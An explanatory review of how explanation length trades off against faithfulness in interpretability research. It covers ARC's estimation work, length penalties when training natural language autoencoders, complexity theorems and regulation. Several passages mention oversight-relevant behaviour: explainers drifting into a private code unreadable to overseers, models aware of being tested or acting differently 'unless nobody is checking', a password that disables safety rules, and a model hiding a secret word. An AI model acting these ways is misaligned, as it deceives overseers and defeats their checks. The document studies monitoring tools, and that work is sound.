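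The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found a group of neurons that track the largest number so far, sometimes leaving one number out. It used this idea to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99%. But most of the trained network's other neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the accuracy. A description can therefore be correct, and even useful for designing a better network, without explaining the original one.

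### From surprise to compute

ARC now focuses less on surprise than on the error of an estimate for a given amount of computation. The estimate has to come from the network's structure, not from running the network on examples, and the goal is to do at least as well as random sampling. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), an algorithm uses the explanation to make the estimate, and no person needs to understand it.

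This approach works for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. They summarise each distribution by its means and covariances and, for more accuracy, by higher-order terms that measure how far it departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of these terms reduces the error but takes more computation, so a more accurate estimate still needs a larger description.

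For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it was often slower in practice because the researchers had not optimised it for real hardware. For rare events, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as running N samples.

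Training creates specific higher-order patterns that this method would not track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the algorithm "advice" about which patterns matter and updating that advice after every training step. The advice might describe a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights, in effect compressing them. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which would be far too long to read but much shorter than a list of the network's behaviour on every input.

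ARC does not yet know what form the advice should take. Mike Winer of ARC wrote in June 2026 that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to lead the organisation, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour through training, which Christiano considers less likely than not. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

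## Penalising explanation length during training

ARC can accept explanations that are too long to read because it plans to give them to an algorithm. Researchers who want people to read the explanations can discourage length while they train the explainer, with a reward of the form

reward = accuracy − λ × length

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each token in the explanation. At λ = 0.002, a 50-token sentence is worth including only if it raises accuracy by more than 0.1. Researchers have to choose λ for training, whereas in a two-part code the amount of data determines the trade-off between length and accuracy.

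Small changes in the length penalty can have abrupt effects. Suppose an explainer can write any of the three labels for "stop" or no label, and accuracy is measured by IoU.

| Label | Words | IoU | Reward at 0.15 per word | Reward at 0.25 per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "stop" | 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
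| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

With the lower length penalty, the complete label gets the highest reward, while with the higher one the explainer does best by writing nothing. No length penalty gives the three-word label a higher reward than every alternative, although a three-word limit would select it.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is an early method that uses this kind of penalty. It explains a classifier's prediction on a single input by fitting a simple model to imitate the classifier near that input. The fitting minimises the imitation error plus a measure of the simple model's complexity, such as the number of input features it uses.

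A length penalty can also be so large that training worsens the results researchers care about. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning that a small language model writes before answering maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each token subtracted 0.005. On one benchmark, the average length fell from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, but accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. Explanations may be easier to shorten than reasoning, because the model needs its reasoning to find the answer.

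### Training a natural language autoencoder

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are a good place to test a length penalty because their training already has a numerical reward. An NLA has a verbaliser, which describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from that text. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

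Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair in two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. This usually gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.
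2. In reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and earns more reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time.

The reward in the second stage is roughly

reward = −(squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations) − β × (drift from the warm-start wording)

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes it as comparing the verbaliser's probabilities for each next token with those it had after the warm start.

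The reconstruction term doesn't require readable text, so a private code that only the reconstructor could decode would get as much reward as clear English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as FVE rose. The warm start and the KL penalty keep the descriptions close to ordinary prose.

The safeguards against a private code seem to work reasonably well so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly. A private code would probably not have survived those changes. But writing quality declined steadily during training, and the researchers think that enough optimisation would eventually produce such a code.

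### A cap on length

The standard recipe caps the length of an explanation but does not penalise each token. The cap is 150 tokens for the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and under 500 for the Claude NLAs. For the open-model NLAs, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report an average length of 130 tokens in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. At that average, the 4.7 million explanations they generated contain over 600 million tokens, so even a modest reduction in length would save a lot of computation.

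Extra tokens below the cap incur no length penalty. The KL penalty can even discourage shorter explanations, because the warm-start summaries have a typical length. Anthropic's prompt for those summaries allowed up to 150–200 words. The length of an NLA's explanations may therefore depend more on that prompt than on how much there is to say about an activation.

A simplified calculation shows how the KL penalty can discourage shorter explanations. Suppose the warm-started verbaliser would end its text at a certain point only 10% of the time, and further training makes it always stop there. The drift is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, so with β = 0.01 the KL penalty is 0.023. With a length penalty of 0.001 per token, stopping there increases the total reward only if it saves more than 23 tokens, even if the missing text would not have helped the reconstructor.

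A cap discourages obvious filler, because useless words take up space that useful ones could fill. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, then stopped completely within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the disappearance to the 150-token limit. A constant sentence is the easiest kind of filler to remove, though, since it provides no information about any particular activation.

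Researchers can also combine a length cap with a per-token penalty. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder subtracted 0.01 from the reward for each token after the first 192. During that run, reward rose by 0.109 while FVE rose by 24.5 percentage points, or about 0.0045 of reward per point. Each extra token therefore reduced the reward about as much as losing two points of FVE, which makes the penalty close to a hard limit.

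### A price on every token

For *NLA length penalty* (2026), syvb trained several NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a penalty on every token. All began from the same warm start and had 250 steps of reinforcement learning. The changes below are relative to an NLA with no length penalty.

| Price per token (λ) | Length | FVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 28% shorter | 0.007 higher |
| 0.002 | About 40% shorter | 0.015 lower |
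| 0.03 | Usually a few words, occasionally none | Below the level after the warm start |

The gain of 0.007 is not good evidence that a penalty improves reconstruction. In ceselder's run, FVE fell by 0.013 between two measurements only ten steps apart, so differences of this size may be noise. The reductions in length are much too large to dismiss as noise. At least for this model, an NLA can use over a quarter fewer tokens with little or no loss in FVE.

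The explanations might have become even shorter with more training, because their length was still falling at both of the low penalties when the runs ended. The size of the penalties also suggests this. If the unpenalised explanations averaged 130 tokens, a 40% cut would save 52 tokens, adding 0.104 to the reward at λ = 0.002. If reward and FVE had the same relationship as in ceselder's run, the 0.015 drop in FVE would lower the reward by only about 0.007. The verbaliser could then have lost much more accuracy and still had a net gain in reward.

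It is less clear whether the result would hold for other models. A larger model may represent more at each token, and syvb suspects its explanations would contain less unnecessary text. Comparing runs at equal numbers of steps may also be unfair, because runs with shorter explanations finish sooner and could have trained for more steps in the same time.

A mistake in the main experiment also left the reconstructor untrained during reinforcement learning. This could have made the penalty look worse than it is, since the reconstructor could not adapt to terse text. It also kept the two models from developing a private code together. A partial rerun gave similar results, as did smaller tests that continued training the NLAs Anthropic had released.

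### Missing information or fewer words

Some of the original text was evidently unnecessary for reconstruction, but syvb did not determine how much the verbaliser shortened explanations by leaving out information and how much by stating the same information in fewer words. A language model could help measure this by listing the separate claims in the long and short explanations. If the lists were about equally long, most of the reduction would come from wording.

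There is some evidence that omission accounts for part of it. In the smaller tests, the penalised explanations tended to look like cut-down versions of the originals. Other experiments found that large parts of an explanation contribute little to reconstruction. Explanations from the open NLAs usually have three paragraphs, on the type of document, the surrounding text and the last token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* found that removing the first two paragraphs from explanations of Gemma 3 12B hardly affected reconstruction, while removing the last made it much worse. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA trained to write only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for one that wrote all three.

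syvb suggests that a small penalty might also remove spurious claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some support for this, since deleting true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. If false claims help less, a price per token should remove them first. But the pattern was noisy for individual texts, and reinforcement learning doesn't always make explanations more accurate. In the control run of *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of claims that a judge considered plausible fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. That run had a cap rather than a price, so the effect of a price on accuracy is still unknown.

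### What rebuilds an activation and what an overseer needs

At λ = 0.03, the explanations mostly repeated the last few words of the input, or only its final token. These explanations are useless to anyone who already has the input, but they earn reward because the reconstructor is a copy of the target model's earlier layers and can recompute much of the same activation from the same words.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well this works on the same model. A reconstructor trained on just the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. Their NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its explanations contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens quoted from the input, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA.

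A length penalty therefore favours text that reconstructs the most activation per token. Suppose ten tokens about the last words of the input raise accuracy by 0.5, and ten tokens about the model's suspicion that it is being tested raise accuracy by 0.004. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, each phrase reduces the score by 0.01, so the verbaliser should keep the first phrase and drop the second. An overseer would almost certainly prefer the opposite. These numbers are invented, but syvb thinks it plausible that a model's awareness of being tested takes up only a small part of its activations.

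Useful information can disappear even without a length penalty. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 NLAs through 500 iterations of training with a 150-token cap. In one test, they had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems without writing working, then checked whether the NLA's text mentioned a plausible method. In another, a judge used the text to estimate when a passage from a book was written. Scores on both tests improved during the first 100 iterations and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful to the reconstructor may have pushed out details more useful for auditing.

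Other useful information became easier to find. For most of training, NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to hide, and at naming a concept that researchers had added to its activations. The information needed for reconstruction evidently overlaps with the information useful for oversight, but how much depends on what the overseer wants to know. A per-token penalty would probably force more trade-offs over what an explanation includes, so researchers who test one should measure performance on these tasks as well as FVE.

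Šekrst and Geld argue that the criterion itself is the problem, because text can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing what the activation does. A licence plate can be enough to look up everything about a car, but it doesn't explain how the engine works. Shortening the text increases this concern, because the shortest text that identifies an activation may be closer to a licence plate than to a description.

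One remedy is to reward the content overseers want. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 iterations of training in which a language model judged whether each explanation's claims were true. This made the claims substantially more accurate and did little harm on most of their other tests. When they used the judge throughout training, however, the explanations became vague and hedged. An explainer can avoid both errors and length penalties by saying less.

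Another possible remedy is to give the reconstructor the last few tokens of the input, so that the verbaliser would get little reward for repeating them. The NLA with an FVE of about 0.8 would then start from a baseline of 0.64 and recover 0.16 of the remaining 0.36, or about 44%. A net gain in bits needs the same correction when the receiver can already predict part of the record. The reward would still not favour the remaining information that matters for safety over the rest.

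### Compressed and unnatural wording

If a verbaliser saves tokens by changing its wording, its explanations could become harder to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested how a length penalty affects grammar, though not in NLAs. They trained a small language model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The model could describe each event correctly with a longer or a shorter phrasing, for example by including or omitting an optional "that".

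People use both the long and short versions, depending on the context. In every run with a length penalty but no KL penalty, the model learned to choose the short version almost every time. The preference also spread to phrases that were not part of training, such as "sure that" and "so that", but to only one of the four less closely related constructions that the researchers tested. With a KL penalty, the model still shifted towards short versions, but more gradually.

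Leaving out "that" is harmless in most sentences, but many such small omissions could together make an NLA's explanations hard to read, and only the KL penalty in the reward discourages this. Raising β would keep explanations closer to the warm start in style, but also in length. Researchers therefore have to set the length and KL penalties together, and a setting that gives short explanations with a high FVE may not give readable ones.

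Shortening an explanation may not save much reading time. In Lage and colleagues' timing experiment, extra concepts slowed people down much more than extra lines did. If that holds for NLAs, an explanation with a third fewer words but just as many ideas would be only slightly quicker to read, and might be slower if the grammar were unusual. A useful experiment would give people explanations from NLAs trained with several different length penalties and measure how quickly and accurately they could answer questions about the model.

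Researchers could also repeat the paraphrase test at each penalty strength. If rewriting a short explanation in full sentences lowered FVE much more than rewriting a long one, the short one would probably rely on a code that readers can't see. syvb says a systematic check for this would be worthwhile.

### Explanations that run from coarse to fine

A single length penalty sets the same compromise between brevity and detail for every reader. One proposal in response to syvb's results is to train a series of NLAs, starting with a high penalty and lowering it each time. Each NLA would start from the previous one and might learn to write what its predecessor wrote, then add the next most useful details, so that a reader could stop at any point.

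The idea resembles a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several SAEs of increasing size at once, each containing the smaller ones. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features, which encourages it to learn general concepts. The larger ones can add more specific concepts.

In *NLA ordered-features*, syvb adapts this approach to text. The verbaliser lists about ten features of an activation, and training cuts the list off at a random point before the reconstructor reads it. The reconstructor always sees the beginning but seldom the end, so the verbaliser should put the most useful features first. Suppose one feature adds 0.4 to FVE and another adds 0.2, and half of the time the reconstructor sees only the first item:

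- With the more useful feature first, the average FVE is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5.
- With the less useful feature first, it is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4.

syvb released this model as a proof of concept without reporting results. If it works, researchers could plot FVE against length for a single explanation instead of training a new NLA for every price.

The order would still reflect what helps reconstruction. The first item would probably describe the end of the input, and a suspicion of being tested might come last, where a busy overseer would miss it. Stopping early could also mislead a reader, for example if the first item were "the model intends to follow the instruction" and the eighth were "unless nobody is checking".

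## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

A reader who stops early will miss some details, however well the explainer orders them. Two theorems address whether any explainer could avoid this. Rao proves that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some input. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system cannot operate in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. Both theorems concern exact explanations and imply much less about approximate ones.

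### The complexity gap theorem

The complexity gap theorem says that if an explanation g has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model f, meaning that its shortest program is shorter, then f and g differ on at least one input. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose g matches f on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. So K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

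Rao requires the explanation g to be simpler than the model f by more than a constant, but the proof works without that constant. The theorem nearly restates the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes f, since no shorter program could do the same job. The shortest perfect explanation is therefore exactly K(f) bits long. That may be far less than the model's file size, since a network with billions of parameters could in principle compute something simple.

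The theorem doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose the inputs are 100-bit strings, and a model follows a one-line rule except on one randomly chosen password. The password adds about 100 bits to the model's shortest program, and an explanation that omits it is wrong on one input in 2¹⁰⁰. If the inputs and the password had 1,000 bits, the gap in complexity would be ten times larger, but the explanation would be wrong on only one input in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. That one input could still matter a great deal, for example if the password disabled the model's safety rules.

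The theorem also doesn't specify how large the error is. Rao adds a lower bound on the error at the worst input, equal to the smallest possible change in any output. For yes-or-no outputs, this means a wrong answer on at least one input. For outputs that can be any number, the smallest possible change is zero, so the bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

Random functions, at the other extreme, have no pattern to explain. Rao claims that for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false as stated. With 20-bit inputs, the table has about 1,049,000 answers. An explanation that lists the first 60% of them and guesses "no" for the rest would take about 629,000 bits and be wrong on about 20% of inputs. Rao's proof supports the claim for explanations up to about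 18% of the table's length.

Rao also proves that beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. But the error is zero once the explanation reaches K(f) bits, so the statement is automatically true beyond that length. It provides no evidence of diminishing returns for shorter explanations.

Trained networks can fall between the password and the random function. The small transformers that find the largest of four numbers are right 99.92% of the time on average, so the explanation "it outputs the largest number" is wrong on roughly 13,000 of the 17 million possible inputs. If those exceptions followed no pattern, listing them would take about 157,000 bits, not counting the wrong answers, which is far more than stating the rule takes.

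In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) cites Rao's theorem and argues for the stronger conclusion that no full explanation of a language model exists and that the valuable capabilities are exactly the unexplainable ones. Cheng reasons that a full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules, and therefore an expert system (a program built from if-then rules), but expert systems have proved weaker than language models.

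The history shows only that the rule sets people managed to write were weaker, which gives little evidence about much longer ones. Even if no full explanation exists, the unexplained part may not be the valuable part. In the networks that find the largest number, for example, the short explanation describes the useful ability and leaves only the mistakes unexplained. Cheng does accept that local and approximate explanations are useful.

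### How length grows with the number of inputs

To get actual quantities, Rao assumes that the model's output changes smoothly. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. Suppose the model has d inputs, each between 0 and 1. Rao's explanation divides the input space into a grid with m cells along each side and stores the model's output at the centre of each cell. No point is more than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). Keeping it to δ requires

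m ≥ L√d / (2δ)

and the explanation has to store mᵈ values. With L = 1, the numbers are:

| Inputs | Values stored for an error of 0.1 | Values stored for an error of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 64 | 225 |
| 3 | 729 | 5,832 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 1,126 trillion |

For a fixed number of inputs, the length therefore grows at most in proportion to (L/δ)ᵈ × log(L/δ), where the logarithm accounts for the digits of each stored value. This is an upper bound, and many functions have much shorter explanations. For example, the average of ten inputs satisfies the smoothness condition, and one line explains it exactly.

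Rao also offers a lower bound to show that exponential growth is unavoidable. Under this bound, an explanation of k bits has a worst-case error of at least some multiple of L × 2^(−k/d). A constant function is a counterexample, because it meets the smoothness condition for any L and has a short, exact explanation. The formula wouldn't show exponential growth even if the bound were true. Solving it for k gives a length of about d × log₂(L/δ), which is 33 bits for ten inputs and an error of 0.1.

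A counting argument shows that some smooth functions need very long explanations. Suppose a function has ten inputs, and each side of the input space is divided into four, which makes 4¹⁰, or about a million, cells. In each cell, the function either rises to a peak of 0.125 or sinks to a trough of −0.125, returning to zero at the cell's edges. These million independent choices give about 2 to the power of a million possible functions. Any two of them differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and most need about a million bits because there aren't enough shorter programs. The argument doesn't establish whether any particular trained network resembles these functions.

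Real data may also occupy only a small part of the input space. Rao shows that the exponent then depends on the dimension of the data, measured by how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover the data grows as the boxes shrink. If a model has 1,000 inputs but its data lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10, but the construction would still use about 10²⁵ boxes for an error of 0.1 with L = 1. Readable explanations of such models have to use some pattern beyond smoothness.

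### Local and global explanations

A local explanation only has to be accurate near one input. Rao claims that the length of an explanation that is accurate within a distance r of that input grows only with log(Lr/δ), regardless of how many inputs the model has.

The proof works when r is at most δ/L, because the output then changes by no more than δ and a single number is enough. With L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the explanation could be "the output is about 0.7" for everything within 0.1 of the chosen input. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into small balls and describes a program that finds the ball containing the input and returns its value. But the program has to store or compute those values, and storing one for each ball makes its length grow exponentially again. If the neighbourhood covered the whole input space, the claim would imply short explanations for all the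 million-cell functions, which is impossible.

A local explanation never has to be longer than a global one, because an explanation that is accurate everywhere is also accurate near each input. The local one can be much shorter, but it isn't always easier to find. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study explanations that list enough inputs to determine a decision, whatever the values of the others.

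Suppose a lender approves anyone who has savings, or who has both a job and a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, "savings" alone settles the decision, and so does "job and guarantor". A single decision can have exponentially many minimal lists like these, but only one minimal list works for every applicant, and here it contains all three inputs. Bassan and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about computation, that finding the smallest list for a neural network or a decision tree is harder for one decision than for all decisions together. The reverse is true for linear models.

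### The four-way impossibility theorem

Suzuki and Wang also take into account how well the model does its job. Let x be a prompt, y the correct response and Q(y|x) the probability that the model gives that response. A completely faithful explanation for x is a text from which a fixed program, the interpreter, can compute the probability of every possible response to any desired precision. If the text takes ℓ bits, then

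log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. The constant c depends on the interpreter and the programming language, but not on the model, the prompt or the response. Suzuki and Wang define perplexity as 1/Q(y|x) for the whole response, so the first term is the model's surprise at the correct response, in bits. Averaged over prompts and responses, the theorem says:

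expected log perplexity + expected explanation length ≥ expected Kolmogorov complexity of the response given the prompt

up to the constant and the logarithmic term. If responses are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation must be long.

The proof builds a two-part code:

1. The interpreter uses the explanation to compute the probability of every response.
2. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding places the responses along a line from 0 to 1, giving each an interval as wide as its probability. Enough binary digits to pick out the interval for y serve as its codeword, which takes at most log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + 4 bits.
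3. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together form a program that outputs y when given x.
4. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest such program, so it can't be greater than the length of this one.

The logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

### How much length the theorem requires

A program can always contain the response and print it, so C(y|x) exceeds the length of the response by at most a constant. A 300-word response at 16 bits per word is about 4,800 bits long. Apart from the constants, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation longer than the response itself, and anyone who can read the response could read an explanation of that length.

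The model's surprise lowers the requirement further. The table compares three invented environments, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

| Correct response | Complexity | Surprise for the best possible model | Shortest explanation the theorem allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the prompt | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 7,000 new random bits each time | 7,000 bits | 7,000 bits | 0 bits |
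| The same 7,000 random bits each time | 7,000 bits | 0 bits | 7,000 bits |

An environment that produces 7,000 new random bits each time is complex by Suzuki and Wang's measure. The best possible model of it gives every string the same probability, and "7,000 random bits" is a short and completely faithful explanation of that model. The impossibility result applies only if good performance means low surprise, which no model can achieve in some environments.

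The last row of the table closely follows Suzuki and Wang's example of a case where the bound is restrictive. The explanation in that row has to be long because it must include the memorised response. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) makes a similar point about a source that sends one of two messages. The source's entropy is at most one bit, but each message can be as complex as we like.

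Another limit is that the theorem can't require more bits than it takes to describe the correct probabilities. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that the expected complexity of an outcome exceeds the entropy by at most the bits needed to describe the probability distribution, plus a constant. No model's expected surprise can be below the entropy. The limit follows from applying the same reasoning to prompts and responses.

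Suzuki and Wang extend the result to explanations of the whole model by noting that these must be at least as long as the explanation for any one prompt. This gives the same small bound. Their definitions also allow a list of prompts to count as one input and the list of responses as one output, which gives a much larger bound. If a model knows a million unrelated facts, each containing 20 bits of information, an exact explanation of how it answers all million questions needs about 20 million bits, or 1.25 million words at 16 bits per word.

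They also note that the theorem covers a model's internal states if researchers add them to the model's output. This quickly raises the bound's maximum possible value, since the activations of one GPT-2 layer at one token take 5,376 bits. The actual bound could be much lower if the activations have a shorter description.

### Testing the premises

Suzuki and Wang leave interpretability undefined but treat shortness as necessary for it, because people can read and remember only a limited amount. They estimate that a person reading day and night would take about seven years to read the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight. They add that the requirement also applies to long texts with regular patterns, since those patterns would allow a shorter version.

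This does not account for long, irregular texts that people use without reading in full, such as dictionaries. An explanation must be short if someone has to take in all of it, but not if they only need to look up one entry.

The reader's knowledge is a bigger difficulty. In the proof, c is below minus three times the length of the interpreter. This hardly matters if the interpreter is small, but one that contained as much knowledge as an educated person would presumably be very large. If it included a language model with a billion parameters at 16 bits each, c would be below −48 billion bits, and the inequality would hold for any ordinary response, even with an empty explanation. For a reader who already had the right reference model, "it behaves exactly like the reference model" could be a short and completely faithful explanation.

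Complete faithfulness is the most demanding premise. It requires different explanations for two models that differ only in the ninth decimal place of one probability, a far stricter standard than any score for labels or formulas. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work, but their inequality also applies to approximate explanations, because each is an exact explanation of some other, usually simpler, model. In the last row of the table, a 6,000-bit explanation would leave at least about 1,000 bits of surprise. Below the bound, each bit removed from the explanation adds at least about one bit of surprise, which a reader may be happy to accept.

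The remaining premise is that the environment is complex enough. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can compute the expected complexity in practice. They hypothesize that language is complex in this sense, because computer programs wrote poor text before large language models. That is plausible, but the theorem requires an explanation only if the complexity exceeds the model's surprise, and they don't estimate the size of the difference.

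The theorem also depends on how complexity is measured. The paper shows that using the complexity of the rule that gives the correct probabilities would not work. Moving a tiny amount of probability between two responses, one of them extremely complex, makes that rule extremely complex too. A model that ignores the change still performs almost as well as possible, and it can have a short, completely faithful explanation.

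### What kinds of explanation remain possible

An exact explanation of a large language model almost certainly can't be short for a reader without extensive background knowledge, because the model has learned too many unrelated facts. Neither theorem rules out a short explanation that is right on 99.9% of inputs, or one that covers a single decision. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more hopeful conjecture, Explanatory Optimism, about understanding "most" of a model's behaviour. But researchers have not yet defined "most" precisely or proved the conjecture.

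An explanation can also be exact without predicting every output. "The applicant's gender never affects the decision" can be true of every input while leaving most of the model unexplained. Bassan and colleagues formally define features that are redundant in this way and connect them with checking models for bias. Such a statement is short, although proving it for a large network could take an enormous amount of computation.

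### Claims about regulation

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error. Rao argues that an unrestricted model can be more complex than any explanation people can follow, so the explanation must contain some error, and that this error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows. In the password example, the share of wrong predictions shrinks as the gap grows, which contradicts the last step. The conclusion holds only if "negligible" means no mistake on any input.

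The theorems don't show that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act contradicts itself, though Rao suggests it may. By Rao's account, the article requires high-risk systems to stay accurate and to be transparent enough for users to "interpret the system's output". But a system's accuracy is different from an explanation's accuracy, and users can interpret one output without being able to predict all the others.

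The practical advice is more convincing. Rao recommends that regulators state how complex an explanation may be and how much error it may contain, with stricter limits on error for riskier uses. Rao also recommends different requirements for different purposes, since an auditor and a person affected by a decision need different explanations. The error-complexity curve supports part of this advice, because no explanation can meet a requirement that lies below the curve. But the curve can't determine which uses deserve stricter limits. Regulators would also have to specify whether they mean average or worst-case error.

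Rao also wants regulators to check in advance whether a requirement is feasible. Anyone can prove a requirement feasible by producing an explanation that meets it. Proving it infeasible is much harder, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Limiting the form of explanation, for example to decision trees with at most 20 nodes and a fixed set of conditions, would at least make the number of candidates finite.

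Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators to assume that explanations will always be incompletely faithful. That assumption is sensible for large language models but not for every model. A bank that makes decisions with a ten-rule scorecard can publish the whole scorecard, and Suzuki and Wang themselves make an exception for simple environments.

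Their theorem also doesn't show which parts of a model's behaviour matter. A short explanation could cover nearly all of that behaviour and still leave out a password that turns off the model's safety rules. Regulators who accept incomplete explanations would need to ask which inputs the explanations fail on, as well as how often they fail.

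## Whether oversight needs explanations humans can read

An explanation that failed on no inputs at all could still be useless to a regulator who couldn't follow it. This concern leads to an argument for keeping explanations short even when longer ones predict more:

1. Oversight requires a person to judge the content of an explanation.
2. People can take in only a limited amount.
3. Past that limit, extra accuracy can't improve the person's judgement.
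4. So an explanation that is too complex no longer helps people oversee an AI system.

The second step is not enough to establish the third, because someone who reads only the relevant page of a thousand-page explanation benefits if that page is accurate. The first premise is also questionable, because people might have an algorithm or another AI system use the explanation for them.

### The case for readability

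Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict standard of transparency called simulatability. A model is transparent in this sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton was writing about models, but the same test applies to an explanation that makes predictions, because it is itself a small model.

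Simulatability could depend on the total size of the model or on the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million end points, yet a person can follow any single case in 20 steps. Lipton also acknowledges that what counts as a reasonable time is subjective.

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* considers a looser standard that allows unlimited time and scratch paper. Anyone patient enough could then do a neural network's calculations by hand. The post still doesn't count the network as interpretable, because a person who had stared at the weights for hours would have no idea why it made its decisions once the exact numbers were out of sight. For oversight, knowing the reason for a decision probably matters more than being able to repeat the arithmetic.

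In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) apply the limit to large models. They argue that researchers want a highly detailed description of a model with terabytes of weights that still fits in a person's short-term memory. A paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress a model's behaviour that far, and suggest that if someone could, a much simpler and more efficient model might do the same job.

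That last inference doesn't always hold. "It always plays the best move" describes a perfect chess program briefly and exactly, but it wouldn't help anyone write an efficient one. The size comparison also applies only to explanations of everything a model does, not to an explanation of one surprising answer.

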